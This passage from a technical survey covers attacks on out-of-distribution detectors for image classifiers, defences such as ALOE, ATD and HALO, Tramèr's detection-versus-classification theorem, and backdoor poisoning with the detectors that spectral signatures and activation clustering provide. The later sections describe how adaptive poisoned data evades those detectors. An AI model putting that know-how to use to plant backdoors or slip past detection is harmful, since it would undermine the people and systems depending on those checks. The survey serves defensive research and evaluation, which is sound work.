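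### Attacking the wrong part

Several earlier defences had looked safe because their designers attacked the classifier and then checked whether the detector still worked. An attack on the classifier is meant to change the label. The resulting image usually looks like a confident example of the wrong class, which gives a detector no basis for rejecting it.

Suppose a classifier gives an image of a cat logits of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck. A successful attack on the classifier might change these to 2, 5 and 1. The label is now wrong, but the softmax confidence is still 94% and the energy is still −5.07, so the image looks no more anomalous by either score. An attack on the detector might instead change the logits to 2.2, 2 and 1. The label is still cat, but the confidence falls to 47% and the energy rises to −2.95, which could be enough for the detector to reject the image.

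Azizmalayeri and colleagues separately attacked the classifier and the detector in OSAD, a defence that combines training on attacked images with layers meant to remove the attacker's noise. The attack on the classifier cut its accuracy to 42%, but the detection AUROC was still 0.813. When they attacked the detector instead, the AUROC fell to 0.544 while accuracy stayed at 78%. OSAD's designers had tested only the attack on the classifier.

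An attack that targets the right score can still fail if it has no gradient to follow. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) describes attacks on handwritten-digit detectors that got stuck because the anomalies lay in regions where the network's output was completely flat. Starting the attacks from smaller random changes partly fixed this. The evaluation also included images made to attack other networks. Without these transferred attacks, one detector, CEDA, looked much more robust.

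Some claims that the Mahalanobis score resists attacks may also rest on attacks that weren't aimed at it. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) cites work that attributes this resistance to the covariance matrix. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025), attacks on CIFAR classifiers did less damage to Mahalanobis than to ODIN or ASH. But a score can do well simply because the attack targeted something else. In the 2026 experiments described below, for example, a Mahalanobis detector caught 98% of ordinary adversarial images made without trying to evade it.

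Recent papers still differ in whether they attack the detector itself. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) attacks the detection score directly, over a range of budgets. Gursoy and Mansard (2026) base the main robustness claim in *TriScore* on attacks against the classifier, which they acknowledge don't adapt to the detector. Their detector combines energy, closeness to a class boundary and stability under flipping and cropping. It had a better average AUROC than 15 other detectors on each of four ImageNet networks. This is useful evidence about images made to fool a classifier, but we can infer little from it about an attacker who targets all three signals.

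### Rotations, colours and generated images

*ATOM* (2020) describes a simple alternative to pixel noise, in which the attacker makes 75 corrupted versions of each anomaly and keeps the one that the detector scores as most normal. This requires the detector's scores but not its gradients.

Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, searched more systematically, also using only the scores. They tried three kinds of change:

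- moving the image by rotating, shifting, scaling and shearing it
- changing its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue
- replacing it with a new image from StyleGAN2, an image generator trained on the same kind of anomaly

Each kind has only a few settings, between 4 and 64 numbers. The search starts from random settings and repeatedly proposes a small change to them. If the change lowers the detector's score S, the search accepts it. If it raises the score, the search accepts it with probability

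exp( −(S_new − S_old) / T )

where the temperature T is 1 and a score of 1 corresponds to one standard deviation among normal images. A step that raises the score by 1 therefore has a 37% chance of being accepted, which lets the search escape from dead ends. After 2,000 steps, the attacker keeps the lowest-scoring image found.

The table gives AUROCs for four of the detectors, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and images of house numbers as the anomalies. The pixel noise is a weaker, gradient-free attack with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255.

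| Detector | Unaltered | Pixel noise | Moved | Recoloured | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| GOOD | 0.943 | 0.714 | 0.565 | 0.664 | 0.515 |
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |

Mahalanobis had a marked colour bias and confidently accepted pink and cyan images. Changing four colour settings damaged it more than the pixel noise did. GOOD, which its designers trained to resist small pixel changes, was more vulnerable to rotation and shifting than to the noise. CSI did best, probably because its training used similar rotations and colour changes. But on generated pictures of faces its AUROC was only 0.484, so this robustness did not extend to every kind of anomaly.

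The figures for generated images apply to an attacker who can use any house number, because the search could pick any image the generator can produce. That attacker has an easier task than one who must disguise a particular house number. The generator also sometimes produced noise instead of a realistic picture. Yoon and colleagues kept these images because they were clearly not normal, but an attacker who needs a recognisable house number couldn't use them.

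Images found by attacking one detector often fooled another of similar design. The Mahalanobis detector was also vulnerable to images made for quite different detectors. Outlier exposure and CSI, which work on different principles, each detected the worst-case images found by attacking the other.

### Unrecognisable images with the right label

The experiments in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, from July 2026, reverse the usual attack. The attacker distorts a normal image until people can't recognise it, while the classifier keeps its original, correct label. The result is an anomaly that the classifier is almost 100% confident about. To evade a Mahalanobis detector as well, the attacker minimises

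classification loss + λ · M(x′)

while keeping the altered image x′ at least a set distance from the original. In the main test on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, this distance was about 12, which works out at a typical change of 55 brightness steps per pixel value. In a pilot with five people, participants recognised 85% of the unaltered images but only 9% at this level of distortion.

As the previous section described, energy and softmax confidence caught none of these images, while Mahalanobis caught all of them until the attacker adapted and none afterwards. The attack lowers the classification loss, which tends to raise the correct logit, so we would expect low energy. A λ of only 0.001 was enough to evade the Mahalanobis detector, and the classifier kept its label every time. A λ of 0.05 was too large, because the label survived in only 77% of cases.

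Lee and colleagues suggested in 2018 that an attacker would need the detector's class means and covariance matrix, which come from the training data. The attack weakens that reservation because it also succeeded against a second detector fitted on separate data. The attacker only had to know what kind of detector was in use, although the attack did use the classifier's gradients.

Other feature-space detectors did no better. One that compares an image with its nearest training features by angle never caught the distorted images, even before the attacker adapted. Another that reads an earlier layer caught 22% when the attacker targeted only the last layer, but none when the attacker targeted both layers. A version with a separate covariance matrix for each class caught nothing once it had a proper threshold. It had at first seemed to withstand the adaptive attack, but its original threshold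 came from the same data as its covariance matrices, so it also flagged 77% of new normal images. The small-λ attack also worked against a classifier trained on adversarial images.

The Mahalanobis detector's initial success depended on the network. On a small vision transformer, it caught at most 50% of the distorted images before the attacker adapted and almost none afterwards.

### Larger images and other networks

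Most of these experiments used 32-by-32-pixel datasets, and some used few images. With Fort's 128 anomalies, the margin of error on an AUROC is at most about 0.09, far less than the drop from 0.980 to 0.413. The low-resolution test used only 32 images, so its small differences are weak evidence about which score is better.

Image size probably matters more, and Fort's comparison suggests that larger images are easier to attack. There is less direct evidence at ImageNet scale. Gursoy and Mansard found that even attacks aimed only at the classifier reduced several strong detectors to near chance on at least one of the networks they tested. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* repeated its basic experiment with a large ResNet on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, and Mahalanobis again caught nearly all the distorted images. However, the paper's adaptive results are for CIFAR-10.

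The 2022 studies also predate Mahalanobis++, which adds a step that divides the features by their length. This step is easy to differentiate, so the same attacks apply, but we can't tell from the older results how large a change the attacks would need.

The success of these attacks also depends on the attacker's access. The gradient attacks require the network's weights, while the searches over colours and rotations require thousands of scores from the detector. An attacker with neither would have to make images on another network and rely on them to transfer. The distorted images often don't. About half of those made on the CIFAR-10 ResNet kept their label on a second network, and only about 10% kept it when moved from one ImageNet network to another.

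## Which defences held up, and is there a reason detection is hard?

Defences that train the network on attacked images have held up best, though only partly. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the better ones still separate anomalies from normal images when an attacker alters one of the two groups. When the attacker alters both, most do no better than guessing. There is also a theoretical reason to expect detection to be hard, at least for slightly altered images from known classes. A detector that reliably caught such images could be used to build a robust classifier, and robust classifiers have proved very hard to build.

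### Training on attacked outliers

In adversarial training, the defender attacks the training images while the network learns, and teaches it to label the altered versions correctly. This is the main defence for image classifiers, but it gives the network no practice with anomalies. Chen and colleagues, whose attack changed each pixel value by one brightness step, also proposed a defence called ALOE, which attacks unrelated images during training as well. The network minimises

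average over normal images of max_δ [ −log F_y(x + δ) ] + λ · average over unrelated images of max_δ [ C(F(x′ + δ)) ]

Here F is the softmax output, F_y is the probability of the correct class, and C measures how far the output is from an even spread over the classes. With ten classes, C is 2.3 for a perfectly even output and 4.2 if one class gets 91% and the others 1% each. Each maximum represents an attacker searching for the worst alteration δ within the budget. The attacker tries to lower the network's confidence on normal images and raise it on unrelated ones, and training counters both.

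ALOE worked well on CIFAR-10 against attacks with a budget of 1/255. Outlier exposure combined with ODIN was the best detector on unaltered images, and ALOE combined with ODIN matched it there. Under attack, the first had an AUROC of 0.343 and the second had 0.927. ALOE's classification accuracy was only 0.2 percentage points below that of an ordinary network. Attacking both the normal images and the outliers in training mattered. The AUROC was 0.667 when Chen and colleagues trained only on attacked normal images, 0.784 when they added unaltered outliers, and 0.913 when they attacked the outliers too.

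Even at this tiny budget, ALOE with ODIN accepted 42% of the anomalies at the 95% threshold. At 4/255 its AUROC was 0.788 and it accepted 78%. Azizmalayeri and colleagues then trained and attacked ALOE at a budget of 8/255. With softmax confidence as the score, the AUROC was 0.538 when they attacked the anomalies and 0.287 when they attacked both groups. Without an attack it was only 0.843, so training for the larger budget probably also made ordinary detection worse, although the networks and anomalies differed from those in the original tests.

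### Faking anomalies in feature space

Azizmalayeri and colleagues suspected that no single collection of outliers could represent all the anomalies a detector might meet. Their own defence, ATD, therefore invents more. It takes the features f(x) of an adversarially trained classifier and feeds them to a discriminator D, a small network that estimates the probability that an image is normal. A second network, the generator G, turns random noise into fake features and learns to fool the discriminator. The discriminator maximises

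E_normal[ log min_δ D(f(x + δ)) ] + α · E_outlier[ log(1 − max_δ D(f(x′ + δ))) ] + (1 − α) · E_noise[ log(1 − D(G(noise))) ]

where E is an average and α is 0.5. The first two terms cover attacked normal images and attacked photographs of food, which serve as the real outliers. The fake features need no attack because the generator is already searching for features that the discriminator accepts.

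With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, ATD had an average AUROC of 0.943 without an attack. Under a 100-step attack at 8/255, its AUROC was 0.837 when the attack altered the normal images, 0.862 when it altered the anomalies, and 0.693 when it altered both. The adversarially trained features were essential. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced them with features from an ordinary network, the AUROC with both altered fell from 0.693 to 0.029. It fell to 0.511 when they instead trained the discriminator without attacks.

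Lyons Keenan and colleagues retested ATD in 2025 and got an average of 0.489 with both groups attacked. They had trained the feature network without the extra images that the original version used. When they put extra images back, the average rose to 0.591. That average includes handwritten digits, where ATD scored 0.959. On the other five sets of anomalies it averaged 0.518. The original average of 0.693 also included handwritten digits, so ATD's score under attack may be much lower on photographs alone.

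### HALO

HALO, the defence that Lyons Keenan and colleagues propose, tries to avoid the loss on unaltered images by giving them their own terms in the training objective. For a normal image, the network minimises

−log F_y(x) + β · max_δ KL( F(x), F(x + δ) ) + γ · (helper loss)

and for an unrelated image it minimises

KL( F(x′), even spread ) + β · max_δ KL( F(x′), F(x′ + δ) )

KL measures how different two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. In each line, the first term is small when the output on the unaltered image is right, and the second is small when an attack barely changes the output. The defender can change β to trade accuracy on unaltered images against stability under attack.

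Adversarial training has the side effect of making a network's output tend to stay the same under alterations much larger than the budget, and the helper loss counters this. HALO doubles an alteration δ and trains the network to give x + 2δ the label that an ordinary network gives to x + δ. This lets the output change once an alteration exceeds the budget.

The table gives average AUROCs over the six sets of anomalies that Lyons Keenan and colleagues used. CIFAR-10 is the normal data, the budget is 8/255, and ATD has no extra training images. The last column covers only CIFAR-100, one of the two near-OOD sets.

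| Defence | No attack | Normal images attacked | Anomalies attacked | Both attacked | Both attacked, CIFAR-100 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.966 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| ALOE | 0.765 | 0.531 | 0.590 | 0.359 | 0.319 |
| ATD | 0.880 | 0.661 | 0.723 | 0.489 | 0.350 |
| HALO | 0.911 | 0.778 | 0.796 | 0.618 | 0.489 |

HALO's AUROC is about 0.055 lower than that of plain outlier exposure on unaltered images, but much higher under attack. When the attacker alters both the normal and the anomalous images, HALO is still no better than guessing on CIFAR-100 and reaches only 0.574 on TinyImageNet, the other near-OOD set. When CIFAR-100 is the normal data instead, no method reaches 0.5 when both are attacked.

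These figures look fairly trustworthy. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues increased the attack from 5 steps to 120, the average with both groups attacked fell only from 0.631 to 0.618. Attacks that used another network's gradients, or no gradients, did less damage. The usual signs of a failing attack are therefore absent. But the attack targeted the entropy of the softmax output, while HALO's detector used a related score called GEN, so an attack on GEN itself might do slightly better.

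*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) reports a far higher robust detection score for its detector, AROS: 80.1% with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, up from 37.8% for earlier work. AROS passes adversarially trained features through a dynamical system trained to damp small disturbances, so that altered images end up where the unaltered ones would have. It uses fake features as outliers, drawn from the low-probability tails of a Gaussian fitted to each class.

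The attacks on AROS included one with 1,000 steps and an adaptive version of AutoAttack, which is more than most papers try. But the stability theorems behind AROS apply near the system's resting points and don't limit how far a change in the pixels can push the features before the system acts on them. A component that dampens small disturbances may also leave an attacker with little gradient to follow. The result could be real, but it is so far above the others that independent researchers need to test it with their own attacks.

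### Adding noise and taking the median

Adversarial training requires a new network. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, from 2026, describes a defence called ROSS that works with an existing one. It makes 25 copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and scores them all with an ordinary detector. It then takes the median score m and the typical deviation from that median, s. Higher scores mean more normal here, and t is the level that 95% of normal images exceed. The final score is

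min(t, m) + max(0, m − t) · (1 + 0.05/s)

Suppose t is 6. An image with a median of 10 scores 12 when s is 0.1 but only 10.4 when s is 0.5. An image with a median of 5 scores 5 however steady it is. The bonus for steadiness is meant to separate normal images from anomalies whose scores vary widely under noise.

The noise level controls the trade-off. These AUROCs are for CIFAR-10 with GEN as the underlying score and a budget of 8/255:

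| Noise level | No attack | Normal images attacked | Anomalies attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.448 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.549 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.569 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.558 | 0.505 |

ROSS does not get far above guessing at any noise level. The best version in the paper, which uses a different underlying score, had an AUROC of about 0.81 at 2/255, 0.74 at 4/255 and 0.59 at 8/255. With the 95% threshold, it accepted 82% of the attacked anomalies at 8/255.

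Even these figures may be too high, because the main attacks targeted the underlying score and ignored the median and the steadiness bonus. The paper also reports an attack on ROSS itself that averaged over the noise. At 4/255 with five noisy copies, it left the AUROC about three percentage points higher than the simpler attack did. The paper cites this as evidence that the simpler attack is near the best available. But an attack that accounts for the whole detector should do at least as well as one that doesn't, so the result could equally be explained by a weak adaptive attack.

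### What a certificate covers

All of these results come from particular attacks, and a better attack could lower them. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no change to a given image within the budget can push the score past a stated bound.

A simple way to get such a proof is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(2a − b), with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, and the attacker can shift each by up to 0.1. Its output must then lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. Repeating this for each layer gives an upper limit on the network's confidence. The limit is usually loose, because it allows for combinations of values that no single image could produce.

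GOOD, the method in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, provides limits of this kind for anomalies with almost no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) avoids the loss by leaving the classifier unchanged and adding a separate discriminator that provides the guarantee. Suppose the discriminator provably gives every permitted version of a mailbox photograph at most a 10% chance of being normal. If the system gives the classifier's output only 10% of the weight and spreads the other 90% evenly over ten classes, its confidence in any class can't exceed 10% + 9% = 19%, whatever the classifier outputs.

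These guarantees stop an attacker from making an anomaly look normal, but not from making a normal image look anomalous. The 2021 paper states explicitly that its guarantee covers only anomalies. This limit is probably why the guarantee reduces performance so little. A certificate also covers only the images it was computed for. In experiments, GOOD's guarantees carried over from its training outliers to other datasets, but there is no proof that they extend to every future kind of anomaly.

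Whether a defence holds up also depends on which changes the attacker is allowed to make. GOOD's certificate covers only small changes to pixel values, so its weakness against rotated and shifted images, described in the previous section, doesn't contradict the certificate.

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that certifies detection for any network architecture without extra training. It reports detection metrics about 13% better on average than earlier approaches on CIFAR-10. The guarantee covers altered images within a certain straight-line distance of the original. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8/255 moves it about 1.74, so a certificate with a smaller radius doesn't cover every change allowed by the per-pixel limit used above.

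### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Suppose a detection paper claims that its system is 90% accurate on CIFAR-10 under attack at 8/255, where the system may also reject altered images. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proves that, if computing time doesn't matter, this is equivalent to claiming 90% accuracy under attack at 4/255 for a classifier that can't reject images. The detection claim sounds ordinary, but the equivalent classifier would have been a major advance in 2022, when the best one trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255.

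The theorem treats a detector as a classifier with one extra output, "reject". The detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. If a detector is robust at distance ε on all but a fraction β of images, then there is a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2 on all but at most a fraction β.

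The classifier first runs the detector on an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns that label. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts and returns that image's label, or guesses if there isn't one.

The proof takes any x on which the detector is robust and an attacker who has moved it by at most ε/2:

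1. The search always finds something. The clean image x lies within ε/2 of x̂, and the detector accepts x, so there is at least one accepted image in range.
2. The search may find a different accepted image x′, but that image is also close to x. The distance from x to x′ is at most the distance from x to x̂ plus the distance from x̂ to x′, which is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.
3. The detector is robust at distance ε, so any image that it accepts within ε of x gets the correct label. The classifier's answer is therefore correct.

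If the detector accepts x̂ straight away, step 3 applies to x̂ itself.

In a one-dimensional example, the clean image is at 0 and the detector is robust up to a distance of 8. If an attacker moves the image to 4, the classifier searches within 4 of that point, from 0 to 8. It finds the right label because the detector accepts the clean image at 0, and every accepted point in that range has the right label. If the attacker moves the image to 5, the search runs from 1 to 9, so it can miss the clean image and pick up a wrong label at 9. The guarantee therefore stops at half the detector's distance. Similarly, an error-correcting code can correct half as many errors as it can detect.

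The construction is not a practical classifier because it requires finding an accepted image among all those within ε/2. For a neural network, nobody knows how to solve this optimisation problem reliably.

Tramèr also proves the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, the defender can build a detector that rejects an image whenever some image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose an attacker moves x by ε and the detector accepts the result with a wrong label. Then every image within ε/2 of the result has that wrong label, including the point halfway back to x. But the halfway point is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier must label it correctly, which is a contradiction. The drawback is that the detector also rejects any unaltered image on which the classifier isn't robust.

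### Why an impractical classifier matters

The classifier in Tramèr's construction takes too much computation to run, but he argues that it is still relevant to practical detectors because computing power doesn't seem to be what limits robust classifiers. Adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, but that accuracy doesn't carry over to new images, which suggests a shortage of data. The construction needs no more data than the detector did, and it uses its extra computation only when classifying an image, not during training.

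This argument is persuasive, but it isn't a proof. Someone may yet find a way to use vast amounts of computation to achieve robustness, and then a good detector would no longer imply anything surprising.

The best provable results fit the theorem closely. One certified classifier is provably correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 images for perturbations up to 4/255, and a certified detector reaches 37% at 8/255. At twice those perturbation sizes, 8/255 for the classifier and 16/255 for the detector, the figures are 33% and 32%. Tramèr warns that the comparison means less for certified defences, since unlimited computing time would make certification much easier. Still, the option to reject seems to have let the detector handle perturbations about twice as large at similar accuracy, with no further gain.

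### Fourteen published detectors

Readers can use the theorem to quickly check a detection paper by halving the perturbation budget and comparing the claimed accuracy with that of the best robust classifier at the halved budget. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than any that existed.

Most of the papers reported error rates instead of robust accuracy, so Tramèr added up the possible errors. For example, a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues misclassified 5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, missed at most 19% of attacked ones and raised false alarms on at most 20% of normal ones. Its robust accuracy at a straight-line distance of 4 was therefore at least 100% − 44% = 56%. The best classifier he knew of reached 10% at a distance of 2.

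The table shows four detectors that earlier sections described.

| Detector | Dataset | Claimed budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | 4.2 (straight-line) | at least 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (straight-line) | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per value | at least 81% | 59% |
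| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | at least 66% | 79% |

Lee and colleagues' results for the Mahalanobis detector amount to at least 81% robust accuracy at 20/255. If that accuracy held against every attack, the detector would yield a classifier with at least 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, 22 percentage points above the best classifier in 2022.

Classifiers have improved since, but the 2018 detector would still imply a more robust one than any listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The best of its 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers is 75.28% accurate under attack at 8/255. None of the 98 can exceed that at 10/255, because the larger budget allows every alteration the smaller one does. The leading classifier also gets only 93.6% of unaltered images right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary one.

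An accuracy of 81% is possible in principle. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) attacked 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which its best classifier got 7,371 right, and showed people the other 2,629. Assuming that people would have recognised every image the classifier did, their average accuracy on all 10,000 was about 90%. The study was very small, but it suggests that today's classifiers have room to improve.

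The more likely explanation for the Mahalanobis figure is that Lee and colleagues measured it on a fixed set of attacks, none of which adapted to the detector. They didn't claim robustness to every attack at 20/255, but Tramèr interprets the figure as if they had.

The check can give reason to doubt a detector's claim, but it can't confirm one. *The Odds are Odd* was one of the two detectors that passed, because its claim was weaker than what the best classifier already implied. Attackers still reduced its detection rate to zero, as an earlier section described.

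### Where the theorem stops

The proof depends on step 2, which requires a measure of distance in which two short moves can't add up to more than the sum of their lengths. Pixel budgets and straight-line distance have this property. A patch stuck onto part of an image is usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, which lacks the property, so the theorem doesn't apply to patches, including the small stickers that often trigger backdoors.

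It also concerns images that start out normal. When an attacker disguises a mailbox as a stop sign, there is no nearby clean image with a correct label for the search to find. OOD detection is hard for a more direct reason. Chen and colleagues define a robust OOD detector as one that correctly identifies normal and anomalous images under every permitted alteration, which is robust classification with two classes. Rejecting a suspicious image is no longer a safe option, because rejecting an altered normal image counts as an error. That may be why even HALO does so badly when the attacker alters both kinds of image.

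The theorem covers only detectors that judge one image at a time, and it counts a detector as failing on an image if any permitted alteration gets through, even one that no real attacker could find. It does not rule out detection by a defender who keeps part of the detector secret or watches for long series of similar queries.

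## Did outlier detection catch backdoors in image classifiers?

Outlier detection caught many of the standard backdoors that researchers planted in image classifiers, but it missed nearly all the poisoned images made by attackers who knew how it worked. Theorists have since proved that nobody can find certain backdoors by inspecting the network, and that detection is possible under fairly strict conditions.

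### Poisoned training data

An attacker plants a backdoor by adding altered images to a network's training data. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, took CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, such as aeroplanes, put a small mark on each (a single pixel, an X or an L), and labelled them as another class, such as birds. A network trained with these images learned to label marked images as birds. It still classified about 92% of ordinary test images correctly, so a normal accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor. With 500 poisoned images added to the 5,000 normal ones in the target class, the network gave the attacker's label to about 90% or more of the marked test images.

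The attacks in the previous sections altered images after training, usually with a new computation for each image. A backdoor attacker chooses a mark before training and can later put it on any image without further computation, for example as a sticker on a stop sign. But the attacker needs some control over the training data.

This also gives the attacker influence over the features that the detector reads, because the network learns them from the poisoned data. Training on that data is likely to make the network represent the mark strongly, which may help the detector by making poisoned images stand out. But an attacker may also find poisoned data that produces features in which these images don't stand out.

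### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues bet on the first possibility. Their method, spectral signatures, has five steps:

1. Train the network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Collect the features z_i of every image with a given label, and subtract their mean z̄.
3. Find the direction v in which these centred features vary most.
4. Give each image the score ((z_i − z̄) · v)².
5. Remove the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could plausibly have added. Do the same for every label, then retrain from scratch.

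Suppose 10% of the images labelled "bird" are poisoned, and the clean and poisoned features each have a variance of 1 in every direction but have means 10 units apart. Mixing the two groups raises the variance along the line between the means to 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 10, so v points along that line. The overall mean is 1 unit from the clean mean and 9 from the poisoned one, so clean images score 2 on average and poisoned images 82. If the means were only 3 units apart, the variance along the line would be 1.81. If a natural difference, such as that between flying and perching birds, produced more variance than this, v would point along that difference instead, and the method would remove the wrong images.

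Tran and colleagues prove that the score separates the two groups almost completely if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. This guarantee requires the means to be about 7.7σ apart with 10% poison and about 24.5σ apart with 1%. The score may still separate the groups at smaller distances, but the formula shows why a small amount of poison is harder to find.

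The table gives five of their 16 main experiments on CIFAR-10. "Success" is the share of marked test images that received the attacker's label.

| Target class | Poisoned images added | Success before removal | Poisoned images left | Success after retraining | Success on a clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
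| Horse | 500 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Deer | 500 | 99.9% | 0 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

The method removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 experiments, and in all 16 the retrained network was almost as safe as one trained without poisoned images. It also worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class to increase the natural variation. It failed when applied to the pixels instead of the features.

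More poisoned examples got past the detector when the backdoor was weaker. This suggests that an attacker might get more of them through by accepting a somewhat less reliable backdoor.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) observe in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that a backdoored network gives a real speed-limit sign and a marked stop sign the same label for different reasons. For each label, they collect the last hidden layer's features, reduce them to ten dimensions, and split them into two clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each image to the nearer of two centres and adjusts the centres until they settle.

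K-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

- **Retraining.** Train a new network without one cluster and use it to classify the images left out. Clean images mostly get their given label back, while poisoned ones mostly get the label of the class they came from.
- **Size.** Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70% to 30%. A class with 15% poison usually splits 85% to 15%.
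- **Silhouette score.** This measures how much closer images lie to their own cluster than to the other. It was between 0.07 and 0.11 for clean classes and between 0.09 and 0.33 for poisoned ones, so the two ranges overlap slightly.

Retraining was the most reliable of these but the slowest. With 10% poison in MNIST, the clustering put 99.97% of images in the right group, compared with 58.6% when it used raw pixels. It made no mistakes on traffic signs.

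Chen and colleagues saw "no obvious way to circumvent the defense", although they called for further work. They reasoned that the attacker doesn't control the network's design or training, so would struggle to make poisoned data whose features resemble those of the target class no matter which choices the defender makes.

### When poisoned images stop standing out

Both methods assume that clean and poisoned images with the same label form separate clusters in the network's features. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) call this assumption latent separability in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*.

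Early results suggested that outlier detection could fail. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the spectral signatures detector flagged 135 images in a class with 800 clean and 100 poisoned images. Picking 135 at random would have caught about 15 poisoned images, but the detector caught none for most pairs of classes, even though it only had to search the poisoned class. The poisoned images were apparently close to the middle of the class. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also notes that subtle triggers, such as a single pixel, can leave clean and poisoned images poorly separated.

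Qi and colleagues tested the assumption systematically and found that it held, with visible separation, for each of six standard attacks on CIFAR-10. They then tried two adaptive attacks designed to break it by changing only the training data. The table gives the share of poisoned images that four detectors removed. SCAn and SPECTRE are newer detectors that also look for separate groups in the features.

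| Detector | Six standard attacks | Adaptive attack A | Adaptive attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 7% | 0% |

SPECTRE was nearly perfect against standard attacks but failed against the two adaptive ones. After it cleaned the data and the network was retrained, the adaptive backdoors still worked 69% and 95% of the time, compared with at most 8% for the standard attacks. Spectral signatures did only slightly better than chance, given that it also discarded 4.5% of the clean images.

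The older detectors were unreliable even against standard attacks, and activation clustering removed nothing in two of the six cases. One likely reason is that these attacks used only 150 poisoned images, about 3% of a class, whereas Chen and colleagues used at least 10%.

Evading the detectors had drawbacks for the attacker. Attack A worked only 77% of the time before any defence, compared with between 89% and 99.9% for the standard attacks. Both adaptive attacks also became much easier to detect when the attacker used 1,000 poisoned images. And when Qi and colleagues fitted a linear classifier using labels for which images were poisoned, some difference between the poisoned and clean images remained. As with the near-OOD images in an earlier section, the features contained some of the necessary information, but the detectors couldn't extract it. Researchers still build on these methods.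 *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for example, adapts one of them to models of computer code.

### Hats and tennis balls

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) question whether poisoned images are outliers. They pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on the modified dataset tended to classify any picture with a hat as a cat, so the hat worked as a trigger. Yet the poisoned images might not be outliers, because a cat in a hat is a plausible photograph and the label is correct.

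An attacker may not need to alter the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images makes "deer" more likely, though nobody planted either trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors without assumptions is ill-defined, because a trigger is just another feature that predicts a label.

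*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) supports this. It tested activation clustering on triggers found in normally trained networks. The method couldn't distinguish sets of images containing these triggers from clean sets, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the sets with triggers.

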